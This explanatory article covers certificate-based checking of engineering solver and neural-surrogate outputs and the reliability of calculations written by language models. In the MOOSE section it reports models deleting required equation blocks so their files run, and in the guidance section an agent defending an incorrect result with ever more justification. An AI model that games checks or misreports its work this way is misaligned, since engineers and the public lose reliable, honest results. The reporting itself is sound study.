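Engineering answers are usually approximate, so a certificate for one has to establish how far off it could be. A small circuit with two branches between the same two terminals illustrates the method. The first branch has resistors of 1 Ω and 3 Ω in series, and the second has two 2 Ω resistors in series. Each branch totals 4 Ω, so the resistance between the terminals is 2 Ω. Suppose nobody knows this and an unreliable program makes some guesses.

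The program first guesses voltages. One terminal is at 1 V and the other at 0 V, and the program guesses 0.7 V for the midpoint of the first branch and 0.5 V for the midpoint of the second. The power lost in a resistor is the square of the voltage across it divided by its resistance, so these guesses imply a total of

0.3²/1 + 0.7²/3 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5²/2 = 0.5033 watts.

By the Dirichlet principle, the true voltages minimize this total, so the true power is at most 0.5033 watts. At 1 V, the power is 1 divided by the resistance, so the resistance is at least 1/0.5033, which rounds down to 1.986 Ω.

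The program then guesses how a current of 1 ampere divides between the branches, with 0.45 amperes in the first and 0.55 in the second. Power is also the square of the current times the resistance, so the total is

4 × 0.45² + 4 × 0.55² = 2.02 watts.

By Thomson's principle, the true currents minimize this total power among all currents that add up to 1 ampere. At 1 ampere, the power in watts equals the resistance in ohms, so the resistance is at most 2.02 Ω.

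If another program gives 2.1 Ω, that answer is wrong. An answer of 2.01 Ω is correct to within about 1.2%. The bounds are also closer to the truth than the guesses. The guessed currents are each 10% off, but the upper bound is only 1% too high, because the excess power is proportional to the square of the error. If the first branch carries 0.5 − *d* amperes and the second 0.5 + *d*, the total power is 2 + 8*d*² watts.

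Poor guesses still give correct bounds, but wide ones. For example, guessing 0 V at both midpoints and all the current in one branch gives bounds of 0.66 Ω and 4 Ω.

The method works with guesses from any source, as long as the guesses obey two rules. The voltages at the terminals must match the stated values, and the current must be conserved, so that as much leaves the circuit as enters it. If the program guessed 0.45 amperes in each branch, a tenth of the current would be missing, and the same calculation would give an upper bound of 1.62 Ω, which is below the true resistance. A checker therefore has to test both rules before it calculates a bound.

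### Dovelos's checker

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, November 2026) applies these principles to solvers and neural networks for a problem in medical engineering. PDE solvers approximate the solutions of partial differential equations. In pulsed field ablation, a doctor destroys a small area of heart muscle with a strong electric field. In the model, a metal electrode 3 mm long and 1.25 mm in radius touches heart muscle and has blood around it. A grounded box surrounds everything at a distance of 50 mm. The solver has to find the impedance (here just a resistance) between the electrode and the box, and the strength of the field in the muscle.

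The certificate describes a voltage and a current throughout the model, instead of two midpoint voltages and one division of current. Rounding would normally keep the current from being exactly conserved, so the certificate stores the stream function instead, and the checker uses its slopes to calculate a current that is always conserved. The checker, which never runs a solver, compares the voltages on the electrode and the box with a written specification and rejects the certificate if any of them is off by even a billionth of a volt. It then calculates the two powers, keeping track of the largest possible rounding error.

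The impedance bounds for Dovelos's own solver were 93.950274 and 93.950276 Ω. The bounds were the same when FEniCSx, a widely used finite element package, calculated both the voltage and the current on the same mesh.

The bounds on the field were much wider. *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026), a companion paper, divides the muscle into rings 0.25 mm wide and bounds a kind of average field in each. The typical interval was about 2% wide. The checker has only the total error to work from, so it must allow for a large share of that error lying in one ring. These wide local bounds are a drawback for structural engineers, who often need a local quantity such as the peak stress beside a bolt hole. A bound on the average over a small region also doesn't bound the peak inside it.

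The specification is about 220 lines of Python and the checker about 790, short enough for a reviewer to read in full, although both also depend on standard mathematical libraries. On the main mesh, the solver took 9.5 seconds, a fast version of the checker took 1.1 seconds, and the original version, which is easier to audit, took 17.8 seconds.

### Mesh convergence studies

Engineers usually estimate numerical error with a mesh convergence study, in which they solve the same problem on finer and finer meshes and see how the result changes. Suppose three meshes give 98, 95 and 94 Ω. The second change is a third of the first. If later changes keep shrinking at that rate, they will total 0.5 Ω and the result will settle at 93.5 Ω. A common rule, the grid convergence index, multiplies the remaining 0.5 Ω by a safety factor of 1.25, which gives a band of about 94 ± 0.6 Ω.

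This worked very well for Dovelos on well-designed meshes. For the field in two of the rings, the mesh study gave bands of about ±0.00001%, while the certified intervals were ±0.3% and ±7%. But the bands are only estimates. With FEniCSx and a mesh that a typical user might choose, the band for the impedance ran from 93.5687 to 93.9499 Ω, narrowly missing the true value of 93.9503 Ω. A safety factor of 3, which some experts recommend in such cases, would have widened the band enough to include it. On another series of meshes, the field at the edge of the electrode changed more with each refinement, so the rule did not apply there.

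A mesh study also compares a solver's results only with each other. If the program solves the wrong equation, its results can converge as smoothly as a correct program's and still be wrong.

### Planted bugs and programs written by language models

Dovelos planted five bugs, one at a time, in a correct program. Each changed a single line. The true impedance is 93.95 Ω.

| Planted bug | Reported impedance | Checker's result |
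|---|---|---|
| Top of the box insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 Ω | Certificate rejected |
| Only the bottom face of the electrode at its set voltage | 390.9 Ω | Certificate rejected |
| Conductivities of muscle and blood swapped | 136.7 Ω | Claim refuted (bounds 88.62 and 93.98 Ω) |
| Volume of each ring calculated as if it were flat | 0.393 Ω | Claim refuted (bounds 40.34 and 93.98 Ω) |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 Ω | Claim refuted (bounds 93.90 and 93.98 Ω) |

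All five results settled as the mesh became finer, so the five programs passed a mesh study. The insulated box is the most troubling case, because an engineer would have no reason to doubt an impedance that is only 0.2% off. The checker caught the error because the specification requires the voltage at the top of the box to be zero, and it was not.

These programs returned only voltages, so Dovelos used a separate program, which he calls an adapter, to supply the current. The adapter works from the conductivities in the specification and takes about as long as a solver. Even when he gave it a voltage of zero everywhere except at the boundary, it found an upper bound that was correct to four decimals. The refutations of 136.7 and 590.0 Ω therefore came from what amounts to a second solution of the problem, and any independent solver would probably have exposed these bugs too. But if two solvers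 disagree, an engineer still has to find out which one is wrong, whereas the checker also verifies the adapter's current.

The source of the current matters. In the companion paper, the solver with swapped conductivities supplied its own current. The resulting bounds were 88.6 and 220.9 Ω, and the solver's claim of 136.8 Ω lay between them. The checker could report only that the claim was unsupported, meaning that the interval was too wide to prove it within the chosen tolerance.

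Dovelos also asked language models to write solvers from the same specification. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct 88-line program, the one in which he planted the bugs, and the checker certified its result to within 0.1%. Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model, wrote two programs that didn't work. One crashed but still signaled normal completion, so an automated system might have missed the failure. The other was 814 lines long and never solved the equation. It left every point at 0 V except on the electrode, and the impedance it calculated was too low by a factor of 1.5 million. Its results settled as the mesh became finer, but the certified interval ran from almost zero to 93.98 Ω, so the checker reported the claim as unsupported. An engineer with a rough idea of the impedance would also have noticed this error.

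### Certifying the predictions of neural networks

Dovelos first ran his solver for a range of cases and extracted a few typical patterns of voltage and current from the results. For each new case, his most successful networks predict only how much of each pattern to add, and the program sets the boundary values exactly. The sum automatically satisfies the two rules for a certificate.

One network had a single input, the ratio of the blood's conductivity to the muscle's, and was trained on ratios from 1.7 to 3.75. A second network also took the electrode's length as an input. Dovelos tested both networks inside and outside their training ranges and compared the certified intervals with 90% conformal intervals, which are calculated from errors on held-out examples.

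| Network and test cases | Width of certified interval, relative to impedance | Cases in which the conformal interval was right |
|---|---|---|
| One input, inside range | At most 0.002% | 5 of 6 |
| One input, outside range | 0.8% to 15% | 0 of 6 |
| Two inputs, inside range | At most 0.002% | 12 of 12 |
| Two inputs, outside range | 0.27% to 25% | 0 of 8 |

The certified interval contained the true impedance in all 32 cases. The conformal intervals failed in all 14 cases outside the training range, where the errors were at least nine times what the intervals allowed. The conformal guarantee does not cover such cases, and a user who did not know the training range would have had no warning. With the certificate, the user can see that an interval 25% wide is too imprecise for the design and run the solver instead.

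The one-input network also predicted the impedance directly. Inside the training range, this prediction was off by 0.02% to 0.9%, while the impedance calculated from the predicted voltages was off by about 0.0001% at most. The checker refuted the direct prediction in every case. Many engineers would accept an error of 0.02%, so an office using such a checker would want to set its own tolerance before treating a refuted claim as a failure.

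Checking each answer removes most of the network's speed advantage. A prediction takes about a millisecond and a check about a second. Compared with a solver that takes 9.5 seconds, the network is thousands of times faster without the check but only about nine times faster with it. A firm that searches thousands of designs might therefore check only the ones it intends to use.

### Small errors that spoil the field

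Dovelos had much less success with Fourier neural operators, a popular kind of network that predicts the value at every mesh point separately. He trained one on 64 solutions and tested it on a case inside its training range. With 1 V on the electrode, its voltages were typically off by 0.36 millivolts, which makes it a good surrogate by the usual measure. But the impedance calculated from those voltages was 98% to 99% too low, and the certified intervals were at least 1,000 times as wide as the impedance.

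This happens because the field depends on differences in voltage between neighbouring points. Some mesh cells near the corners of the electrode are only a nanometre thick. If the errors on the two sides of such a cell differ by 0.1 millivolts, the network adds a false field of 100,000 volts per metre. The networks that combine patterns avoid this because the patterns come from a solver and are smooth across the thin cells.

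Stress depends on differences in displacement in the same way. Suppose a surrogate predicts displacements in an aluminium bracket, and its errors at two neighbouring points differ by a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. If the points are 2 mm apart, the false stress is about 3.5 megapascals, which hardly matters. If they are 0.01 mm apart, it is about 700 megapascals, nearly three times the battery bracket's limit of 250. Someone who tested only the displacements would miss this stress error.

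Dovelos retrained the operator to reduce the error in the field's energy, which made the intervals about ten times narrower. Fitting the original operator's output to the solver's patterns narrowed them to between 0.16 and 4 times the impedance, still too wide to use. He had not tuned these networks, and the mesh he needed for tight certificates has extremely thin cells. An earlier operator on a uniform mesh also failed, but so did the correct solution when he transferred it from the same mesh, because points 0.2 mm apart are too coarse for the field at the electrode's edge. The results are therefore weak evidence against neural operators in general, but good evidence that a small average error in one quantity can hide a large error in another calculated from it.

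### Reasons for caution

Dovelos tested his own checker on a single problem and chose the bugs himself. He says that five bugs and three programs are too few for statistics, but he has published the code so others can repeat the experiments. The small number of cases matters less than it would for an ordinary test, because the bounds follow from a theorem that Prager and Synge published in 1947. However, the experiments can't show how often the intervals will be narrow enough to be useful on other problems.

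The theorem also guarantees nothing if the checker has a bug. The checker, the adapter and Dovelos's solver share the code that identifies boundary points, so a mistake there would affect all three. In the terms of the qualification standards, a firm that relied on certificates would have to qualify the checker instead of the surrogate. This is an improvement, since the checker is short and readable.

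A certificate also does not protect against errors in the specification. If someone enters the circuit's 3 Ω resistor as 2 Ω, the checker will find tight, valid bounds around 1.71 Ω for the wrong circuit. Combining certificates can partly protect against uncertain values. Dovelos used 17 of them to bound the field for every ratio of conductivities from 1.7 to 3.75. At 1,000 V, the predicted depth of destroyed muscle stayed between 3.50 and 3.75 mm across this range.

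Numerical error may be a smaller problem than uncertainty about the field strength that kills muscle, which the predicted depth depends on. The companion paper cites estimates of 270 to 500 volts per centimetre from fitting the model to the depth of the damage, and 790 to 1,000 from fitting it to the width. Only comparisons with real tissue, not certificates, can resolve this conflict.

Prager and Synge developed their theorem for elastic structures, so an engineer could in principle have certified the stresses in a wall like the one that failed in Sleipner A. A certificate would need stresses that balance the water pressure everywhere, and stresses with only 53% of the correct shear do not. The checker would have rejected them, or found a wide interval if an adapter had supplied stresses that did balance. But it would have accepted the Norwegian formula for the strength of the wall if the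 specification included it, and it would not have detected that the stirrups stopped too low.

### Cheaper checks

Few engineering tools return certificates, so design offices will mostly have to use simpler checks. One is to put the answer back into the equation and calculate the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. This doesn't require solving the problem a second time, but the error can be large even when the residual is small. Suppose a machine part vibrates close to its natural frequency, where the spring force and the inertia almost cancel. For each millimetre of movement, the spring pushes back with 100 newtons and the inertia offsets 99 of them, so a load of 1 newton moves the part by 1 mm. If a surrogate predicts 1.5 mm, the spring force is 150 newtons and the inertia offsets 148.5, leaving 1.5 newtons to balance the 1-newton load. The residual is 0.5 newtons, only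 0.3% of the spring force, although the predicted movement is 50% too large.

To turn a residual into a bound on the error, someone has to prove how much the equation can amplify the residual. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) does this for several neural operators. For the simplest equation, the guaranteed bound was about five times the true error. For a wave equation near resonance, the true error was 0.0007 and the bound was 18, which is correct but too loose for an engineer to use.

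Residuals calculated at a limited number of points are even weaker evidence. Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that such residuals do not by themselves certify the solution's values. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) offer algorithms in *Trustworthy AI in Numerics* that estimate a network's residual accurately enough to accept or reject its solution at a chosen accuracy, for equations with a known bound on how much a residual can be amplified into solution error.

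A conservation balance is even simpler. The forces at a bracket's supports should add up to the load, and the water leaving a pipe network should equal the water entering it. An engineer can do such checks, including the half-the-load check for the tricell wall, in minutes with any tool. But a balance tests little of what happens inside the structure. In the circuit, a program could wrongly put 90% of the current in one branch and still have 1 ampere entering and leaving. If developers have built the balance into a neural network, even its bad predictions will pass.

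Certificates require a current that is conserved at every point and a voltage that agrees with it. Small violations can have surprisingly large effects. Dovelos tried a bound that accepts a current that is not exactly conserved and adds a penalty. When he calculated the current with the method that needs the least computation, the bound gave no finite upper limit on the impedance, even for his own accurate solver, because of tiny cells at the corner of the electrode.

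The remaining option is to run the solver again on selected cases. This shows the surrogate's full error there, including the error in the peak stress, and it works for any problem the solver can handle. But as with the battery bracket, a few random runs will probably miss a single bad case, and the solver will repeat any error that the surrogate learned from it. The engineer should therefore refine the mesh or use a different solver when checking results that decide a design.

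Re-running the solver may be the better choice even where certificates exist. If a surrogate returns only a voltage, the adapter takes about as long as a solver, so the firm may as well run the solver and certify its result. FEniCSx took only 1.9 seconds to compute the voltage in Dovelos's problem, while the fast checker takes about one second. Certificates save more time on larger meshes, where checking took as little as 4% of the time his own solver needed.

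### Nonlinear and three-dimensional problems

Dovelos's problem is linear (doubling the voltage doubles the field everywhere), steady, and symmetrical enough to reduce to two dimensions. Crash simulations and most flow problems have none of these properties. He explains how to extend the certificate to three dimensions, with a mesh of small tetrahedra and a different way of storing the current, but has not built this. A certificate for the battery bracket would need that extension, a checker for elasticity, and useful bounds on peak stress. If checking then took a tenth of the solver's time, the firm could check the surrogate on all 400 load cases in ten hours instead of running the solver for 100 hours.

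The complicated shapes of real parts are another obstacle. *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the error for such shapes by placing each one inside a simpler shape, or a simpler shape inside it, and running a fast solver on the simpler shape. The method works on solutions from neural networks or any other source, and covers some time-dependent problems, such as heat flow.

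Answers to mildly nonlinear problems can also be checked. *Equilibrated-flux residual certification for verified existence and outputs* (Ishizaka, 2026) adds a step after the ordinary finite element solver, without changing the solver itself. This step can prove that a true solution exists close to the computed one and give an interval for the quantity the engineer needs.

The bounds become looser when a boundary inside the material moves, as when ice melts. *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (Damircheli, 2026) derives guaranteed error bounds for networks that solve such problems. The certified errors were below 27% and 33% of the size of the solution for melting in one dimension, and below 50% for an expanding disk in two dimensions. These limits are far too wide for most design decisions. They also do not cover the position of the melting front, which may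 be what the engineer wants to know.

For a simple nonlinear model of viscous flow, Hsiang and colleagues calculated an error bound about 430 times the true error. They also studied a chaotic equation, in which small differences grow exponentially. The error bound grows exponentially too, so it was not useful there, but they could bound the residual at each of 25 time steps. It stayed below 10 for the first eight steps and then jumped to around 100,000. An engineer would learn from the jump that the prediction had failed, but the low residual in the early steps would not show how accurate it had been.

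## Independent checking when language models write or review calculations

An engineer can read the script, solver input file or calculations that a language model writes, even though the model's weights are as unreadable as a surrogate's. A reviewer with a textbook can find a wrong exponent in such a script. The finished script also runs without the language model, so an office can test it like any other script.

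### When reading the calculation is enough

A competent check of the text is usually all an auditor needs for a short calculation. Suppose a language model writes one page on the shear capacity of a concrete beam, with a clause number beside each formula. The checker compares the formulas with the standard, traces the dimensions to the drawings and repeats the arithmetic. If everything agrees, the auditor would gain almost nothing from knowing how the model produced the page.

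Independent checking gets harder as the number of calculations grows. If a careful check takes 20 minutes and the model writes 200 calculations in an afternoon, checking them all takes about 67 hours. An office that has set aside two days will have to skip some or read faster.

A checker who reads a script line by line can also miss an omission. A script might check the battery bracket for 399 of its 400 load cases and use the right formula for each. Every line is correct, so the checker will notice the missing case only by comparing the script with a list of load cases drawn from the design brief. If the language model that wrote the script also wrote the list, the case may be missing from both.

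Reviewers also get tired, and someone who has found nothing wrong in 150 calculations will probably read the next one less carefully. More accurate models could make this worse, because errors would become rarer but no less dangerous. A person's mistake often comes with other signs of trouble, such as missing units or a crossed-out figure, while a language model's mistakes usually have the same tidy layout as its correct work.

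### Input files that run but describe the wrong problem

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models make this mistake in MOOSE, an open-source finite element framework. A MOOSE user describes the problem in a text file, where each block adds a term to the equations or sets a boundary condition. A model of heat spreading through a plate might have one block for conduction, another for the change over time and a third for a heat source. If the heat source block is missing, MOOSE will still run and produce a believable but wrong temperature field.

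The researchers wrote 220 requests covering seven families of physics, and an expert wrote a correct input file for each. A separate program reconstructed the equations from each generated file and compared them with the expert's. It gave a score from 0 to 1 for agreement on the terms of the equations, the boundary and starting conditions, some coefficients, and whether the problem changes with time. The researchers counted a file as faithful if it scored at least 0.85. In one test, three models could repair their files using only feedback from attempts to run them:

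| Model | Started running | Ran and was faithful | Ran but was not faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |

About half the files that ran therefore described the wrong problem. Song and colleagues summarise this as 39–40% of all cases "solving the wrong physics", but the figure includes wrong boundary conditions as well as wrong equations. It may also include files that would have crashed later, because the test accepted a file if MOOSE started solving before the first error or ran for two seconds without one. The score tends not to reflect wrong material properties. Of the flawed first drafts, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or materials, and these averaged 0.94.

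Repairing a file until it runs can introduce new errors. When a block referred to an undefined material property, the models commonly deleted the block. If that block represents change over time, deleting it stops the error message, but MOOSE then calculates a steady state even though the engineer asked how the temperature develops.

When the models received a list of mismatched equations instead, the share of files that ran but were unfaithful fell to between 28% and 31%. In this version, the program compared each file with a list of requirements that the model had extracted from the request, because an engineer with a new problem has no expert file to use for comparison. If the model misreads the request, the file can match the list but describe the wrong problem. An engineer could reduce this risk by checking the list, which is much shorter and easier to read than a MOOSE file.

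Two smaller tests also used MOOSE. In *AutoMOOSE* (2026), 15 of 25 generated simulations passed every check. In one fault, the generator wrote placeholder constants instead of the properties of copper, which a reviewer would catch only by looking up the values. *MOOSEnger* (2026) had better results on ten problems with the model Gemma 4 31B. All ten files matched the request, and eight ran and gave accurate solutions. The other two didn't run, which is relatively harmless because they gave no results that could mislead anyone. Ten problems are too few to outweigh the larger benchmark, and all of these rates could be quite different for routine building calculations. Still, these results show that a successful run is poor evidence that a file is right.

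### The Institution of Structural Engineers' guidance

The Institution covers language models in a companion to its guide on calculation by computer. Lockhart compares a language model to a junior engineer who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. Engineers should ask for one step at a time, such as the shear capacity of a column, along with the clause number, the formula and the definition of every symbol. They should do the calculation themselves, with the standard open because the model may invent an equation. Whoever checks the result should treat it as they would a graduate's work.

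Comparing a language model to a graduate helps a checker decide how carefully to check, but it helps less in deciding what to do about a doubtful result. A checker would normally ask the graduate to explain the result, but a language model's explanation may be as unreliable as its calculation. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of simulations for semiconductor processing, describes an agent (a language model that operates software) that gave sophisticated and consistent arguments for an incorrect result. When prompted further, it gave more justification instead of correcting the result. The checker should therefore settle the question using the standard or a separate calculation.

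Lockhart strongly discourages using a language model as the independent checker. Designers may use one to find omissions or inconsistencies in their own work, but once they issue the work, a competent chartered or licensed engineer has to check it and accept responsibility for it.

The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, the main UK standard for motorways and trunk roads, has checking categories from 0 to 3 for highway structures. A separate organisation has to check Category 3 structures, which are the most complex. For Categories 2 and 3, Lockhart asks designers to state in the documents they give the checker which language model they used. The checker should not use the same model, or any tool built on it, for the independent analysis. Many company tools are "wrappers" that send requests to a commercial model under another name, so two firms with different products may be using the same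 model.

Finding out whether two tools are related can be difficult. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An office that can't get a clear answer from its suppliers could run both tools on calculations with known results and compare their mistakes.

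### Limited ability and shared errors

The guidance gives several reasons for its caution, and some may soon be out of date. Its evidence on arithmetic is an answer GPT-4 generated in June 2025 when asked how reliably language models calculate. The answer listed arithmetic mistakes, invented clauses and confused units. The Institution reviewed it, but it is a model's description, not a measurement, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 in 2023. The same answer listed writing code among the strengths of language models, and a model that writes and runs a script doesn't need to do the arithmetic itself.

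More recent experiments suggest that the best models can write accurate programs for well-specified problems. In one from June 2026, described below, 27 of 48 generated programs made no errors in a million tests. The MOOSE results are less encouraging, and neither experiment involved choosing the right clause of a structural code. The objection that language models cannot check calculations is therefore reasonable for now, but it could weaken with each new generation of models.

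Another objection is that a language model reviewing a calculation may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. Suppose, for illustration, that the drafts for a large project contain 1,000 errors and that each of two checks misses 5% of them. The first check misses 50. If the second check's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 5% of those 50, so two or three errors remain (0.25% of the total). But if the second check misses 60% of what the first missed, 30 errors remain (3%). Each check still catches 95% of errors when tested alone, but together they leave 12 times as many errors as independent checks would.

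With these numbers, a less accurate checker could be more useful. An engineer who misses 30% of errors, independently of the first check, would leave 15 of the 1,000 undetected, half as many as the more accurate second check whose misses overlap with the first's. Improving both models also helps less when their misses overlap. If each check missed only 2.5% of errors and the overlap stayed at 60%, 15 errors would remain, while independent checks of that quality would leave fewer than one.

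### Knight and Leveson's experiment

This problem predates language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently, using programs written by students at two American universities, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

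The students wrote 27 programs from one specification, which they were not allowed to discuss with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. The paper's statistics imply that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently.

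The benefit of a second program depended heavily on which program it was. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed in all of those cases, although it failed in fewer than 0.1% of cases overall. Many other pairs never failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program that uses the angle at one of three points to check whether they lie on a straight line must accept both 180 degrees and zero, and more than one student forgot zero. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the comparison used limited precision.

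The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the amount of overlap may not apply to other work. Supporters of N-version programming also criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. They had concluded that the method can be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but had not rejected it.

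Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 language models in place of the students. The models worked through five coding systems and wrote in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million test cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. One very bad program raised the expected number, which makes the overlap look smaller than in 1986. The Pascal programs alone had 419 shared failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

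Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. The specification required them to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several coding systems.

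Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote in every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of this improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting could not correct shared mistakes, because two programs with the same fault outvote a correct one.

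### Correlated errors between language models

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve mostly small or older language models write programs for 224 problems. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, a vote among five of the remaining programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The proportion fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

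Even so, single-model groups were correct more often than mixed groups (94% against 91%), probably because more of them came from strong models. An office should therefore not choose a weak model just because it is different. Changing the instructions had almost no effect on whether programs failed the same tests. This suggests that telling a model to act as a sceptical checker will not make it independent of its earlier work, although the study varied only the instructions for writing programs, not for reviewing them.

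Errors also overlap between models from different companies. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The 60% in the illustration above is a different measure, the share of the first check's missed errors that the second check also misses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

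The study also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges tended to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. A language model that checks calculations could approve a wrong formula for the same reason.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and measured the similarity between two models by how much space a compression program saved when it stored their texts together, since it can save more if the texts share patterns. They then compared this similarity with the models' wrong answers on ten separate sets of questions. Agreement averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09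 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore remove about half of the excess agreement, but the measure only weakly predicted agreement for any particular pair.

These studies support the Institution's rule against using the same underlying model for design and checking, but also show that a different model provides only partial independence. A better safeguard is to choose a check that does not depend on the steps most likely to be wrong. For the wall in Sleipner A, the rule that each end carries half the load would have exposed the wrong shear without a second finite element model. An engineer who lists the load cases from the brief before opening the generated script is less likely to overlook one that the script omits. Knight and Leveson similarly noted that hardware designers look for ways components could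 fail together and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to make the components differ.

Human checkers also share errors with designers, as the students did. Engineers read the same textbooks and standards, and a checker who starts from the designer's spreadsheet may accept its assumptions. This is a good reason to use different methods in every check. It does not show that a language model would be as independent of another language model as an engineer is, so it does not settle whether disqualifying only language models is unfair. None of these experiments measured how often engineers miss the errors that language models make.

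An office could estimate how often the second check misses errors that the first one missed by planting known errors in old calculations and running both checks on them, but it would need to plant many. If it planted 200 and the first check missed 5%, only ten would be left for testing the second check. If the second check missed six of those ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

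### Evaluating the language model itself

Some organisations also want evidence about the language model before engineers use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research laboratory. The framework divides evaluation into verification, validation and benchmarking (comparison with other models or earlier versions). Developers can do each of these for the data, during development, at deployment and while the model is in use. Each combination has an automated and a human version, which makes 24 kinds of evaluation.

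A design office that buys access to a commercial model has little control over its data or development. The office can test the model on its own finished calculations before deployment and again whenever the supplier changes the model. Boring and colleagues consider human judgement necessary where no objective measure of correctness exists, and where a wrong output could cause harm. In their work with a small language model for nuclear documents, they also found that good automated scores did not always match people's judgement of the system.

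The framework does not specify tests or pass marks, so an office can't use it to decide when a model is good enough. A trial on finished calculations would still help the office decide how much time to allow for checking. The trial cannot replace checking each new calculation, because even a model with a 1% error rate would make about two errors in 200 calculations.

### Responsibility for checked work

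A language model cannot accept responsibility for a check, even if it never makes the same error as the designer. Lockhart holds the model's user responsible for the quality of the work. On the Institution's check certificate by Lockhart, the checking engineer confirms that the data are accurate, complete and appropriate. An engineer who signs because a language model found no problems has not confirmed this.

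The law may impose a similar limit. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* points out that many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design, and asks firms whether they meet this requirement when they use AI. It recommends that a senior engineer review any structural element that AI designs. This protects the public only if the senior engineer has time for the review and could have done the calculation without help.

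The second condition could become harder to meet. Graduates have traditionally learned by doing routine calculations. Firms may now give those calculations to language models, and some graduates will later have to check such work. IStructE suggests keeping the tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves, though the firm would then save less time.

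IStructE advises firms to set up a procedure for reporting concerns, withdrawing unsafe tools and tracing the projects that an error may have affected before it was found. As with the solver runs behind a surrogate, a firm can trace these projects only if it recorded which model, and preferably which version, it used for each calculation.
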